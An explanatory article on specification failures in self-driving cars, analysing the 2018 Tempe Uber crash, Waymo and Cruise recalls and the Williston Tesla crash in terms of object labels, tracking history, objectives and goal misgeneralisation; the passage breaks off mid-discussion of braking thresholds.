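# Specification failure in self-driving cars

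## How a learned driving system works and what its specification contains

A self-driving car is a road vehicle that a computer steers, accelerates and brakes. Its sensors, software and actuators (the motors and valves that move the steering and brakes) form an automated driving system. Such systems already carry paying passengers. Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. Its cars have covered more than 200 million miles with no human driving, according to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

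Other products keep a person in charge. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines levels of automation by how the driver and the software divide the work. At Level 2, the software steers and brakes while a driver supervises throughout. At Level 4, nobody needs to supervise as long as the car stays within the conditions its designers chose. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier in support of European approval, leaves the driver responsible for watching the road and stepping in.

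Much of the behaviour of self-driving cars comes from machine learning. Engineers adjust the numbers inside a neural network until its output scores well on recorded or simulated driving, rather than writing out what to do in every situation. People still choose what earns a good score, what the software keeps track of, and where the car may drive. If those choices leave something out, a car can do exactly what its designers specified and still hit someone.

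### One cycle of driving

Suppose a woman steps off the kerb far from any crosswalk while an automated car approaches at 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour).

The cycle starts with the sensors. Lidar bounces laser light off surfaces to measure their shape and distance. Cameras capture colour and text, which the system needs to read traffic lights and signs. Radar measures speed, and it works through rain, fog and dust that obscure a camera's view. Waymo uses all three, along with a detailed stored map. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes its newest computer, which handles 13 cameras at once. Tesla relies on eight cameras.

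Next the software picks out the pixels or laser returns that belong to the woman and labels them as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or other object. Later steps depend on this label because the software needs to make different assumptions about what a pedestrian and a lamp post will do next.

A single frame contains little information about motion, so a tracking step matches the woman in the current frame with the woman in earlier frames. If she has moved 14 centimetres in a tenth of a second, she is walking at 1.4 metres per second. Her position, speed and heading are state variables, quantities that the system updates each cycle.

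The prediction stage extrapolates from those numbers. At that pace she will cross a 3.5-metre-wide lane in 2.5 seconds, during which the car would travel 50 metres. The software usually has to consider several possibilities, since she may walk on, stop, or turn back. A nearby crosswalk would strongly suggest that she means to cross, but there isn't one here.

The planner then compares possible trajectories, which are paths with a speed at every point. It penalizes those that pass too close to her predicted positions and selects the best of the rest. A controller turns that trajectory into brake pressure and steering angle. The car moves a little, and the cycle repeats with new sensor data. Waymo runs this cycle on board within milliseconds, and its engineers track the delay from "pixels to actuation".

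Delay matters because the car keeps moving through it. The distance needed to stop is

d = v t + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes take hold, and a the deceleration. The first term is the ground covered at full speed during the delay. The second is the braking itself: the car takes v/a seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2. At 20 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and firm braking of 7 m/s², the car travels 10 metres before it slows at all and 28.6 metres while slowing, about 39 metres in total. Every extra tenth of a second adds two metres.

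### Modular designs and end-to-end designs

In a modular system, each of these steps is a separate program that passes a fixed set of facts to the next. Detection and classification are usually learned, since nobody can write down rules for what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. Engineers have more often written the tracking, planning rules and control by hand, with prediction somewhere in between, and they also chose which facts the programs passed on. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that in early systems a programmer might have chosen to record a vehicle's type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. Later steps had no access to anything outside that list. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told the site that no list of variables is enough to make a good driver.

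In an end-to-end design, one network takes in sensor data and outputs a planned path or steering commands, and training, rather than a predefined list, determines what information passes from one stage to the next. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as the companies taking this approach. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, has said that Tesla switched because its engineers found human values very hard to write as code, even though modules were much easier to debug.

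A pure end-to-end network is harder to debug than a modular system. If a modular car drives at the woman without slowing, an engineer can check the log to see whether the detector found her, which label she got and where the predictor placed her two seconds ahead. A pure end-to-end network need not produce any of those records.

In practice, the main systems of 2026 mix the two approaches. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model with three large learned parts. A fast sensor-fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data and outputs recognisable objects, along with learned lists of numbers (embeddings) that carry detail no engineer chose. A slower vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, handles unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside lanes that are physically clear, where the right response may be to turn around. A "world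 decoder" uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's trajectory. Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) includes a slide of inputs and outputs with the same three parts. A separate validation layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law.

Waymo nonetheless trains the three parts together, passing the error in the final driving decision back through all of them. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo has pointed out that "end-to-end" describes this way of training, however many parts the model has, so by that usage Waymo's system is end-to-end too.

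NVIDIA, which sells driving software to carmakers, runs an end-to-end network for the core driving alongside a conventional perception and planning system that serves as a guardrail. The Mercedes-Benz CLA uses this arrangement. Wayve's published diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", but Understanding AI found no details of how it works. Tesla is the largest company committed to a single network. Citing Tesla's release notes, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *特斯拉FSD V15首批推送* (2026) that version 15 of FSD, which reached its first users in November 2026, upgrades the entire end-to-end network.

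The companies disagree about how much separate checking a learned driver needs. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Waymo has tried both approaches, which makes his claim more credible. The claim also helps Waymo commercially, as Axios noted, because it sets a higher standard for newer rivals to meet.

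Designers still choose what the specification contains. According to Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, Tesla claims that version 15 is better at recognizing potholes, small animals, signs and debris, including chains, and at avoiding deep standing water. Somebody at Tesla presumably decided that those hazards needed work. In an end-to-end system, such decisions show up mostly in the training data and the scoring, where they are harder for outsiders to find.

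### What the specification contains

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, use "specification" to mean telling a learning system precisely what its builders want from it. They focus on the objective. For a car, the word needs a wider meaning, because an objective can only concern things the system represents. Here, the specification means everything that defines what the system should do: the conditions it is intended for, what it represents, its objective, and its rules and limits.

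For the woman in the road, the representation includes whether the software has a "pedestrian" category and whether it can assign a pedestrian a path across the road where the map has no crosswalk.

The objective is the score that training or planning maximizes or minimizes. A planner's objective might reward progress and penalize harsh braking and passing close to people. When a network learns by copying human drivers, the objective may be just the gap between its planned path and the path the human took. Such a score has no term for collisions. Tesla says in its European dossier that its network imitates good human driving, and it lists collision avoidance and safe following distances among the "natural emergent properties" of that learning.

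Developers also add rules and limits to the learned network. Waymo's validation layer contains some of them. Tesla has asked European regulators to let FSD exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to keep pace with surrounding traffic. Allowing this is a choice people make about the specification, and a regulator can accept or refuse it without examining the network.

The intended conditions are called the operating domain, or operational design domain in the industry. They include the roads, speeds and weather in which the system is approved to drive. A domain might cover city streets up to 45 miles per hour, day and night, in rain but not in snow.

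A car can be inside its operating domain and still meet situations unlike those in its training data. The domain defines the conditions in which the car is permitted to drive, while the training data are a collection of real or simulated situations. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in that collection and those the car meets on the road. Koch, Langosco and colleagues, whose experiments are discussed below, give a textbook example from image recognition, in which a classifier that has learned cows from photographs of Alpine pastures will typically miss a cow on a beach. Similarly, the woman crossing mid-block at night may be well inside the operating domain while the training data contain almost nobody like her.

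Rudner and Toner distinguish three meanings of "specification." The ideal specification is what the designers want, for instance that no pedestrian gets hurt, wherever they cross. The design specification is what they build into the system, perhaps yielding at marked crosswalks and keeping clear of predicted paths. The revealed specification is what the car does on the street. A crash exposes a gap between the ideal and revealed specifications, but gives little evidence of whether it arose between the ideal and the design or between the design and the car's behavior.

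### Three faults behind one failure to brake

If a car fails to brake for the woman, a bystander cannot tell why. The failure has at least three possible causes, and each requires a different repair.

The specification may have been wrong or incomplete. If the design assumes that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks, software that follows it perfectly will predict that a pedestrian anywhere else will stay where she is. A badly chosen objective (reward misspecification) is also a specification error. In *Understanding and controlling deviations from required behaviour*, Gadd similarly distinguishes between an automated vehicle's incomplete rulebook and a learned system that has encountered a distribution shift or missed some scenarios in training.

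A system can also fail when its specification was adequate but training produced a different rule that scored just as well. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) reports a deliberate example in a video game called CoinRun. The researchers rewarded a program for reaching a coin that always lay at the far right of the level, and trained it on 100,000 generated levels. When they then moved the coin to random places, the program still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but it ran to the right-hand end, often straight past the coin. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward throughout training, so the score did not favour the intended rule. The program ignored the coin less often when the researchers placed it at random in a small share of the training levels, up to 11%.

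If every pedestrian in the training data who made a driver brake was on a crosswalk, "brake for people in the road" and "brake at occupied crosswalks" fit the data equally well. A closely related fault is causal confusion, in which a network acts on a signal that merely accompanies the right action.

The remaining possibility is incompetence, where the system had the right aim but could not carry it out in the new situation. For example, lens flare might hide the woman, or the detector might have seen too few dark coats at night. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both faults in one program, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert partner. When the researchers swapped in a partner that took a wrong order, the program followed it skilfully and piled up penalties. When they flipped the program's view upside down,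 it got stuck near the top of the map. Shah and colleagues count only the behaviour with the wrong partner as goal misgeneralisation, because they require that the system still be capable of the intended task. They provisionally judge a system capable if a little extra tuning would bring out the right behaviour.

Koch and colleagues classify self-driving car failures as incompetence. They argue that an agent skilfully pursuing a wrong objective can do unlimited harm, whereas incompetence can at worst cause an accident, "say, a self-driving car failing to brake". They mention the car only in passing and analyse no actual crash. The classification is too hasty, because either incompetence or a wrong objective can cause a failure to brake. A car that has learned to brake at crosswalks, and does so very well, also fails to brake for the woman.

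One crash can also contain all three faults. In an invented example, a car's sensors could pick out a pedestrian crossing at night, away from a crosswalk, at 65 metres. The car needs 39 metres to stop, which leaves 26 to spare. The detector is weak at night and finds her 0.6 seconds late, which uses up 12 metres. The design has no path for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, so for another 0.5 seconds the predictor assumes she will stay at the kerb, which uses up 10 more. The planner has learned to slow for crosswalks, and since there isn't one here, it holds its speed for another 0.4 seconds, or 8 metres. The delays use up 30 metres in total, and the car hits her at about 7 m/s (16 miles per hour). Removing any one of them would have let it stop in time. An investigator who stops at the first fault in such a case will find a real cause but miss the others. The fatal 2018 crash in Tempe,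 Arizona, involved a similar crossing.

Two rough tests help separate these failures. If software that followed the specification perfectly would still have hit the pedestrian, the specification is at fault. If it would have avoided her, engineers can replay the scene with a crosswalk painted under her feet. If the car now brakes, it already had the ability to stop for her but had learned the wrong rule. If it still doesn't brake, it probably lacked the ability.

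Specification failures are hardest to distinguish from training failures in a network that learns by imitation. If its recordings show no pedestrians crossing mid-block, one engineer may call the specification incomplete, because people chose the recordings, and another may blame the training. Both could still agree to fix the problem by adding such crossings to the data. But if a modular system's predictor has no path for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, more recordings would not help until someone changed the design.

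## Choosing the object categories: the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road with no crosswalk. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, from more than 100 metres away. Its software tracked her until the impact but never braked for her, largely because of the labels it gave her and the assumptions its designers attached to those labels.

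The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents. It includes a log of the software's labels and predictions during the final seconds before the crash.

### What a label decides

Because prediction depends on the label, a poor list of labels leads to poor predictions. Designers choose that list, and it needs a label for objects that fit none of the others. Uber's software used the labels vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other".

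Designers also choose what each label implies about where an object is going, which the NTSB calls its goal. Uber's software normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane, and it could assign a bicycle the same goal. It assigned no goal to an "other" object, which it treated as stationary and ignored unless the object lay directly in the car's path. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either, although the software might still predict a crossing from her speed if it kept detecting her and labelling her a pedestrian.

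The rest of a prediction comes from the tracking history, which is the list of places where the software has detected the object. The software can estimate speed from two positions, but the estimate is poor if they are close together in time. Suppose each measured position is off by about 10 centimetres. The difference between two of them is then off by about 14 centimetres, since independent errors combine as √(10² + 10²). Over a tenth of a second, that makes the speed wrong by 1.4 metres per second, which is walking pace, so the software can barely distinguish a person walking from a person standing still. Over a second, the error shrinks to 0.14 metres per second.

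When Uber's software changed an object's label, it treated the object as new and stopped using the history collected under the old label. Its prediction then depended on whatever goal came with the new label. The NTSB gives no reason for this design. One plausible reason is that a sudden change of label can mean the tracker has jumped between objects, such as from a parked van to a person stepping out from behind it, and the van's history would then be misleading.

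### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and software. It was driving itself north in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat. Herzberg was crossing from the median on the car's left. The road was dry and had working street lights.

The table below condenses the NTSB's log. The NTSB gives the distances at 5.6 and 3.9 seconds, and the others are estimates based on the recorded speeds.

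| Seconds before impact | Distance from impact point | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 107 m | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 100 m | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 80 m | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 74 m | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 to 52 m | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
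| 2.6 | 50 m | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 48 m | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 28 m | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 22 m | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software never predicted that Herzberg would enter the car's path. Each time her label changed, it had no history of her movement under the new label, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. When a vehicle or bicycle label lasted long enough, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, parallel to the car. At 1.5 seconds, it detected an "other" object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer round it on the right, the direction in which Herzberg was walking. By 1.2 seconds that plan had become impossible, and the software detected an emergency.

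Her real movement was much simpler, and the NTSB's measurements are enough to reconstruct it roughly. She was about 3 metres from the median kerb 5.6 seconds before impact, and about 6 metres from it at 3.9 seconds, when she had just entered the left through lane. She was therefore moving at about 1.75 metres per second. The car's lane began some 10 metres from the kerb, so at that pace she would reach its edge about 1.5 seconds before impact, which is when the lidar detected her there. Extending a straight line through her past positions would have predicted the collision.

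Accounts differ on whether the software could recognise a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, based on documents the NTSB released before its final report, states that it could not. One passage of the final report seems to support this, giving the lack of a crosswalk as the reason the software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. But the NTSB's analysis states that the software could identify pedestrians and did not assign them a goal of crossing midblock. The analysis is more likely to be right, because it fits the report's description of how the software predicted paths. If so, Uber's list of categories did include people like Herzberg, and the design faults were in the goals and the memory attached to the list.

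### The rules for emergency braking

Uber had limited the software's braking to a maximum deceleration of 7 m/s² and a maximum jerk (the rate at which deceleration builds up) of 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software treated the situation as an emergency and began what Uber called action suppression. For one second it held back from braking while it checked that the hazard was real and calculated another path, or until the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began.

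If braking at the permitted maximum could still prevent the collision, the car braked that hard. Otherwise, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

In Tempe, suppression began 1.2 seconds before impact and ended 0.2 seconds before it. The alert then sounded, and the operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

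Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced suppression because false alarms could make the car manoeuvre violently for no reason. Ladkin (2019), in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, thought some of the reasons for such a delay were sound. Ladkin, a system safety specialist commenting on press coverage before the final report came out, pointed out that a car that often brakes where a human wouldn't will get hit from behind. Uber had some reason to worry about this, since 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle struck the test car, though the NTSB does not say how many followed hard braking. The section on braking and steering discusses the general trade-off between delay and false alarms. Uber's version of it was unusually risky because the software relied on a single person to act during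 the second in which it did nothing.

The distances show how much the delay cost. At 44 mph, or 19.7 m/s, the braking part of the stopping-distance formula gives

19.7² / (2 × 7) ≈ 28 metres.

That assumes the brakes reach full permitted strength at once. Under the jerk limit they needed 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to get there. In that time the car would cover

19.7 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³)/6 ≈ 25 metres

and lose 5 × 1.4²/2 = 4.9 m/s. Braking from the remaining 14.8 m/s would take another 14.8²/14 ≈ 16 metres, for a total of about 41.

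At 3.9 seconds before impact the car was 74 metres away, 33 metres more than it needed to stop. At 1.2 seconds it was about 22 metres away and could not stop within the software's braking limits by either calculation. It could have done so until a little over 2 seconds before impact. The Volvo could brake harder than the software allowed. Tempe police put the achievable deceleration on that road at an average of 0.92 g, about 9 m/s², which would stop the car from 43 mph in roughly 21 metres. In theory that is just within the 22 metres available, but any lag in the brakes would have used up the difference.

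### Which change would have left room to stop

Some of the obvious fixes would have achieved little on their own. Adding midblock crossing to the goals the software could assign to pedestrians would not have helped, because it never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. Without action suppression, the software would have started its alert and gentle slowdown 1.2 seconds before impact, when it could no longer avoid the collision within its limits. If it had been allowed to brake hard to soften the impact, but suppression had stayed in place, it would have started braking with less than 4 metres left.

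By a rough calculation, both removing suppression and permitting hard braking would have reduced the impact speed to about 30 to 35 mph under the jerk limit of the time, or a little over 20 mph under the looser limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted afterwards. The car would still have hit her, but the lower speed might have saved her life.

The single change that would have left room to stop was to keep the tracking history when the label changed, and to let that history outweigh the label's goal. Without the second part, a long history would be no use, because the software would still assume that every "other" object is stationary. By 3.9 seconds before impact, the lidar had been detecting Herzberg for 1.3 seconds, during which she had moved more than 2 metres sideways. Stopping within the remaining 74 metres would have taken a deceleration of 19.7²/(2 × 74) ≈ 2.6 m/s², which is ordinary braking.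 That is far below Uber's threshold for an emergency, so the rules about suppression would never have applied.

Ladkin noticed the same flaw. He wrote that if the software recalculates an object's path from scratch every time it relabels the object, it cannot follow a rule such as "whatever we think it is, it is moving". He thought a decent process for identifying hazards would have caught this before the car went on the road.

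The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking would probably have saved Herzberg too if Uber had left it on. Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize competing commands. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, its system slowed the car enough for her to get clear in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, which biases the result in the system's favor, but in a British closed-course test, the standard car also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed a great deal before hitting it.

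Uber made all of these changes. By the time it resumed road tests in December 2018, its software kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed and could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road at any point. Uber had removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the force of an impact, and moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's system could stay on. It had also cut its top testing speed from 45 to 25 mph. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without suppression, but only at the lower speed, where the car needs about 11 metres to stop and so has more time to wait for better evidence.

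Uber also replayed the crash in simulation with software from September 2018. The new version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian at 88 metres and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact. Because this version combined better labelling with a new goal and a new treatment of history, the simulation can't show how much each change contributed.

### Was it a failure of management?

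The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. The contributing causes it listed were Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators, and its lack of measures against automation complacency, which is people's tendency to stop watching a machine that seldom fails. It attributed all of these to Uber's poor safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

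There is strong evidence that the operator was distracted. Her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, including 26.5 seconds without a break on an earlier pass along the same stretch of road. Her last look down lasted about 5 seconds, and she looked up about 1 second before the impact. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

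The company had made such a lapse more likely. About five months earlier, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the footage. The company had no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) make a broader argument from this crash and from a fatal Tesla crash at Williston, Florida, described below. They object to AI safety researchers' habit of sorting accidents by where the technical design went wrong. Cars under test on public roads "were *expected* to fail", they write, so the failures of perception were not the primary causes. They argue that it mattered more whether anyone used the safety measures meant to catch those failures, and Uber neglected both its cameras and its phone policy.

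They slightly misstate the Tempe finding by giving the company's safety culture as the official cause. The NTSB's probable cause was the operator's inattention. The correction arguably strengthens their case for looking beyond the immediate failure. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024), which uses Tempe as one of its examples, warns that a human operator can become a "liability sink", someone who absorbs the blame for outputs that other people's design decisions produced. An account of the crash that stopped at the operator's phone would make the operator a liability sink.

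The management account explains why nobody caught the software's mistake and how it got onto a public road. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber trained its operators to look out for them, using motorised dummies on a closed course, but its software did not include crossing midblock as a goal a pedestrian could have. An organisation with a working process for assessing risk would probably have noticed the mismatch.

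Management failings do not explain why the car predicted that a woman walking across the road would travel along it, or why 4 seconds of sensor data produced no usable speed. Both problems follow from the specification, and any fix has to be technical. An attentive operator would very likely have saved Herzberg, but the software would have made the same error the next time. Specification errors matter much more in cars that now carry passengers with no operator at the wheel to make up for a bad prediction.

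Raji and Dobbe are right about the order of causes in 2018, when a human was supposed to be the safeguard. Their argument is weaker as a reason to pay less attention to technical design, though they don't quite use it that way. They list task design, specification and validation among the neglected errors of engineering practice, and dropping the tracking history is an error of this kind.

### A towed pickup, a bendy bus and a crossing truck

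Similar gaps have appeared in systems from better-run programmes and in ordinary consumer cars. In the following cases, the software had no way to represent a category of object or some other feature of the scene, such as the angle between two joined vehicles.

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight along a shared turn lane, pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup sat at an angle and stuck out into the next traffic lane, where a driverless Waymo car came up behind and struck it. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo car had a passenger, and nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the software's wrong prediction of the pickup's motion to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck.

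Waymo updated its fleet within about a month and then filed a recall, a manufacturer's formal notice of a safety defect to the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covers 444 vehicles, the problem arose when a towed vehicle both stayed at an angle to the one pulling it and did not follow in its track. Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank, so the exact assumption remains unknown. It may have been that vehicles go roughly where they point, or that a towed vehicle follows the one in front, both of which are nearly always true. The second collision shows a hazard peculiar to fleets, in which every car with the same software will make the same mistake until somebody changes the software.

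Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had a different problem with a joined vehicle on 23 March 2023, when one of its driverless cars ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software first detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out from a stop. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front. The bus then slowed down, but the software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow, so the car braked too late.

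Cruise's software did represent the bus as two connected parts, but it relied too heavily on old observations to predict what the part it could no longer see would do, while the part directly ahead was slowing. Uber's software, by contrast, had discarded history that it needed. Cruise had introduced the fault with a software release in January, and it updated all 300 affected cars two days after the crash. Associated Press' *GM Cruise recalls 300 robotaxis after crash involving bus* (2023) reported that Cruise called the collision a fender-bender and said that nobody was hurt.

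The Williston crash killed a driver on 7 May 2016. A Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph on a divided highway under Autopilot, an earlier Level 2 system, when a truck turned across its path. Neither the car nor the driver braked, and the car passed under the trailer. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) estimates that the truck should have been visible to the driver for at least 7 seconds. At 74 mph, the car covers about 230 metres in that time, and with firm braking it could stop in about 80 metres.

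The car's camera system classified vehicles using a large set of images taken from behind. The side of a trailer was not a "true" target in that set, and the radar was designed for vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. NHTSA found no defect. None of the dozen manufacturers its investigators asked had designed emergency braking to handle crossing traffic through the 2016 model year. When NHTSA tested the Tesla and a comparable Mercedes, neither responded effectively to a crossing target. In Rudner and Toner's terms, the car met its design specification but not the ideal one.

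The Tesla did have a way to react to something it couldn't classify. According to the NTSB's Williston report, the cruise control could trigger emergency braking for an unidentified object in the car's path, but only if both the camera and the radar detected it. The car recorded no detection of the truck.

The NTSB proposed dealing with the gap by limiting where the system can operate. A system that cannot detect crossing traffic could be designed to work only on roads that have none. Tesla's manual told drivers to use automatic steering only on limited-access highways, but the software let them use it elsewhere, including on the highway near Williston. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a similar crash that followed in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019, when a Tesla Model 3 hit a truck that was trying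 to cross a highway.

The Williston crash also supports Raji and Dobbe's argument. Over 37 minutes of Autopilot use, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The NTSB concluded that the driver relied too much on the automation, and that checking for hands on the wheel was a poor way to make sure he was watching the road.

### Finer categories, longer memory or no categories

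Designers can respond to such cases by adding labels. They could create one category for people pushing bicycles and another for vehicles being towed at an angle, then train the detector on examples of each. This works well for things that are common and behave distinctively. But somebody has to think of each category beforehand or learn of it from a crash, and few people would have thought to include a pickup being towed backwards at an angle.

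Finer labels also give the software more chances to reclassify an object. If a label has a one-in-five chance of changing on each cycle, and a cycle takes a tenth of a second, the label lasts half a second on average. Splitting "bicycle" into "cyclist" and "person pushing a bicycle" would probably make changes more frequent, because the two look alike. Finer categories could therefore make predictions worse in a system that discards an object's history whenever its label changes.

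Keeping the history across labels solves that problem and costs little. The software then has to decide how far to trust it. A common method is to update each estimate as

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

where K is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the software predicts that the back of a bus will be 20 metres ahead, and the lidar measures 17. With K at 0.2 the new estimate is 19.4 metres, and with K at 0.8 it is 17.6. A low K smooths out sensor errors but reacts slowly when the bus brakes. For the hidden front of the San Francisco bus there was no measurement to correct the prediction, so the safer course was to let the visible rear section decide.

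The most radical option is to do without categories for the basic question of whether something is in the way. An occupancy grid divides the ground around the car into small squares, perhaps 20 centimetres across, and stores for each the probability that something solid is there. Each sensor reading multiplies the odds:

new odds = old odds × P(reading if occupied) / P(reading if empty)

The software doesn't have to identify an object to estimate whether a square is occupied. If a lidar return is four times as likely from an occupied square as from an empty one, three returns in a row raise the odds of occupancy from even to 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%.

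But a plain grid would not have saved Herzberg, because it records only where things are now, as Uber's software did for objects it classed as "other". The grid would have shown something entering the car's lane about 1.5 seconds before impact, when the car had 28 metres left and needed 41 to stop. To help, the grid would also have to store a speed and direction for each occupied square. Engineers can add these by matching the pattern of occupied squares from one moment to the next, which keeps a history of objects without labelling them.

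A grid with motion would probably have done better in Phoenix and San Francisco too, since it would have recorded how the pickup and the back of the bus were actually moving, whatever their shape or attachments. The benefit in Williston is less certain, because a grid can only contain what the sensors detect, and the Tesla had no lidar and recorded no sign of the trailer.

Categories remain useful because they limit false alarms. If a man one metre from the kerb is walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second, a prediction based only on his motion puts him in the road in 0.7 seconds. A car that relied on such predictions would brake constantly for people on pavements. Nearly all of them stop at the kerb, but software can only predict this if it identifies them as pedestrians. Labels should therefore refine predictions, while motion sets a minimum level of caution. The car may use a label to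 predict that a man on the pavement will stop at the kerb, but it should never treat an object already crossing the road as stationary because of its label.

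## Writing the objective: what "do not hit an object" leaves out

A car may correctly predict where everything around it will be in three seconds and still choose a bad path because its objective ranks the paths badly. Most passengers would ask for something close to "do not hit an object", but a planner works with numbers, and designers can turn that phrase into numbers in many ways, some of them dangerous.

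### What counts as hitting an object

Cars drive through steam and fallen leaves all the time, and on a freeway it is usually safer to run over a plastic bag than to brake hard for it. A brick of the same size is worth avoiding. Designers therefore need a rule for which detections count as obstacles, and it has to work even when the evidence is weak.

Chains are hard to detect with lidar. If a lidar's rows of laser beams are 0.2 degrees apart, the rows are about 10 centimetres apart at 30 metres. A taut chain 2 centimetres thick then has roughly a one-in-five chance of being hit by a row in any one scan. Nearly all the other returns come from the open road behind it. Software that ignores isolated returns to avoid braking for rain may ignore the chain as well.

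Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 cars running software that had led to collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 and asked about seven such collisions, the earliest in December 2022. Waymo later told the agency about nine more. Nobody was hurt. Waymo attributes the collisions either to how the software detected the barrier or to how it responded, and leaves the form's field for the cause blank. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the software failed to detect the barriers or detected them and treated them as harmless.

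Waymo finished installing new software on 26 December 2024 and filed the recall the following May. It says the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of these collisions, which is a weaker claim than saying it ended them. The last collision Waymo reported happened on 11 December, while it was still installing the update.

The objective also needs a measure of how bad each collision would be. In May 2024, an empty Waymo car on its way to a passenger in Phoenix pulled over in an alley and hit a wooden telephone pole at about 8 mph. Waymo's June 2024 recall filing, number 24E-049, lists the conditions for such a crash: the pole stood within the boundaries of the road, the map showed no hard edge between it and the driving surface, it was on the car's intended path, and the perception software had assigned it a low damage score.

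The car must have detected the pole, since software can't score something it hasn't found. Waymo has not published its scale, but an invented one shows how a low score could lead to a crash. Suppose the planner calculates a path's penalty by multiplying the chance of contact by the damage score, and stopping in the middle of the alley has a penalty of 2. If the pole has a damage score of 1, which might suit a clump of weeds, a path with a 90% chance of touching it has a penalty of only 0.9, so the planner takes it. With a damage score of 1,000, the same path has a penalty of 900.

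"Do not hit an object" doesn't say how certain the car must be, either. Let p be the probability that something real is in the way, H the harm of hitting it, and B the cost of braking hard for nothing. Braking is worthwhile, roughly, when

p × H > B, or p > B/H

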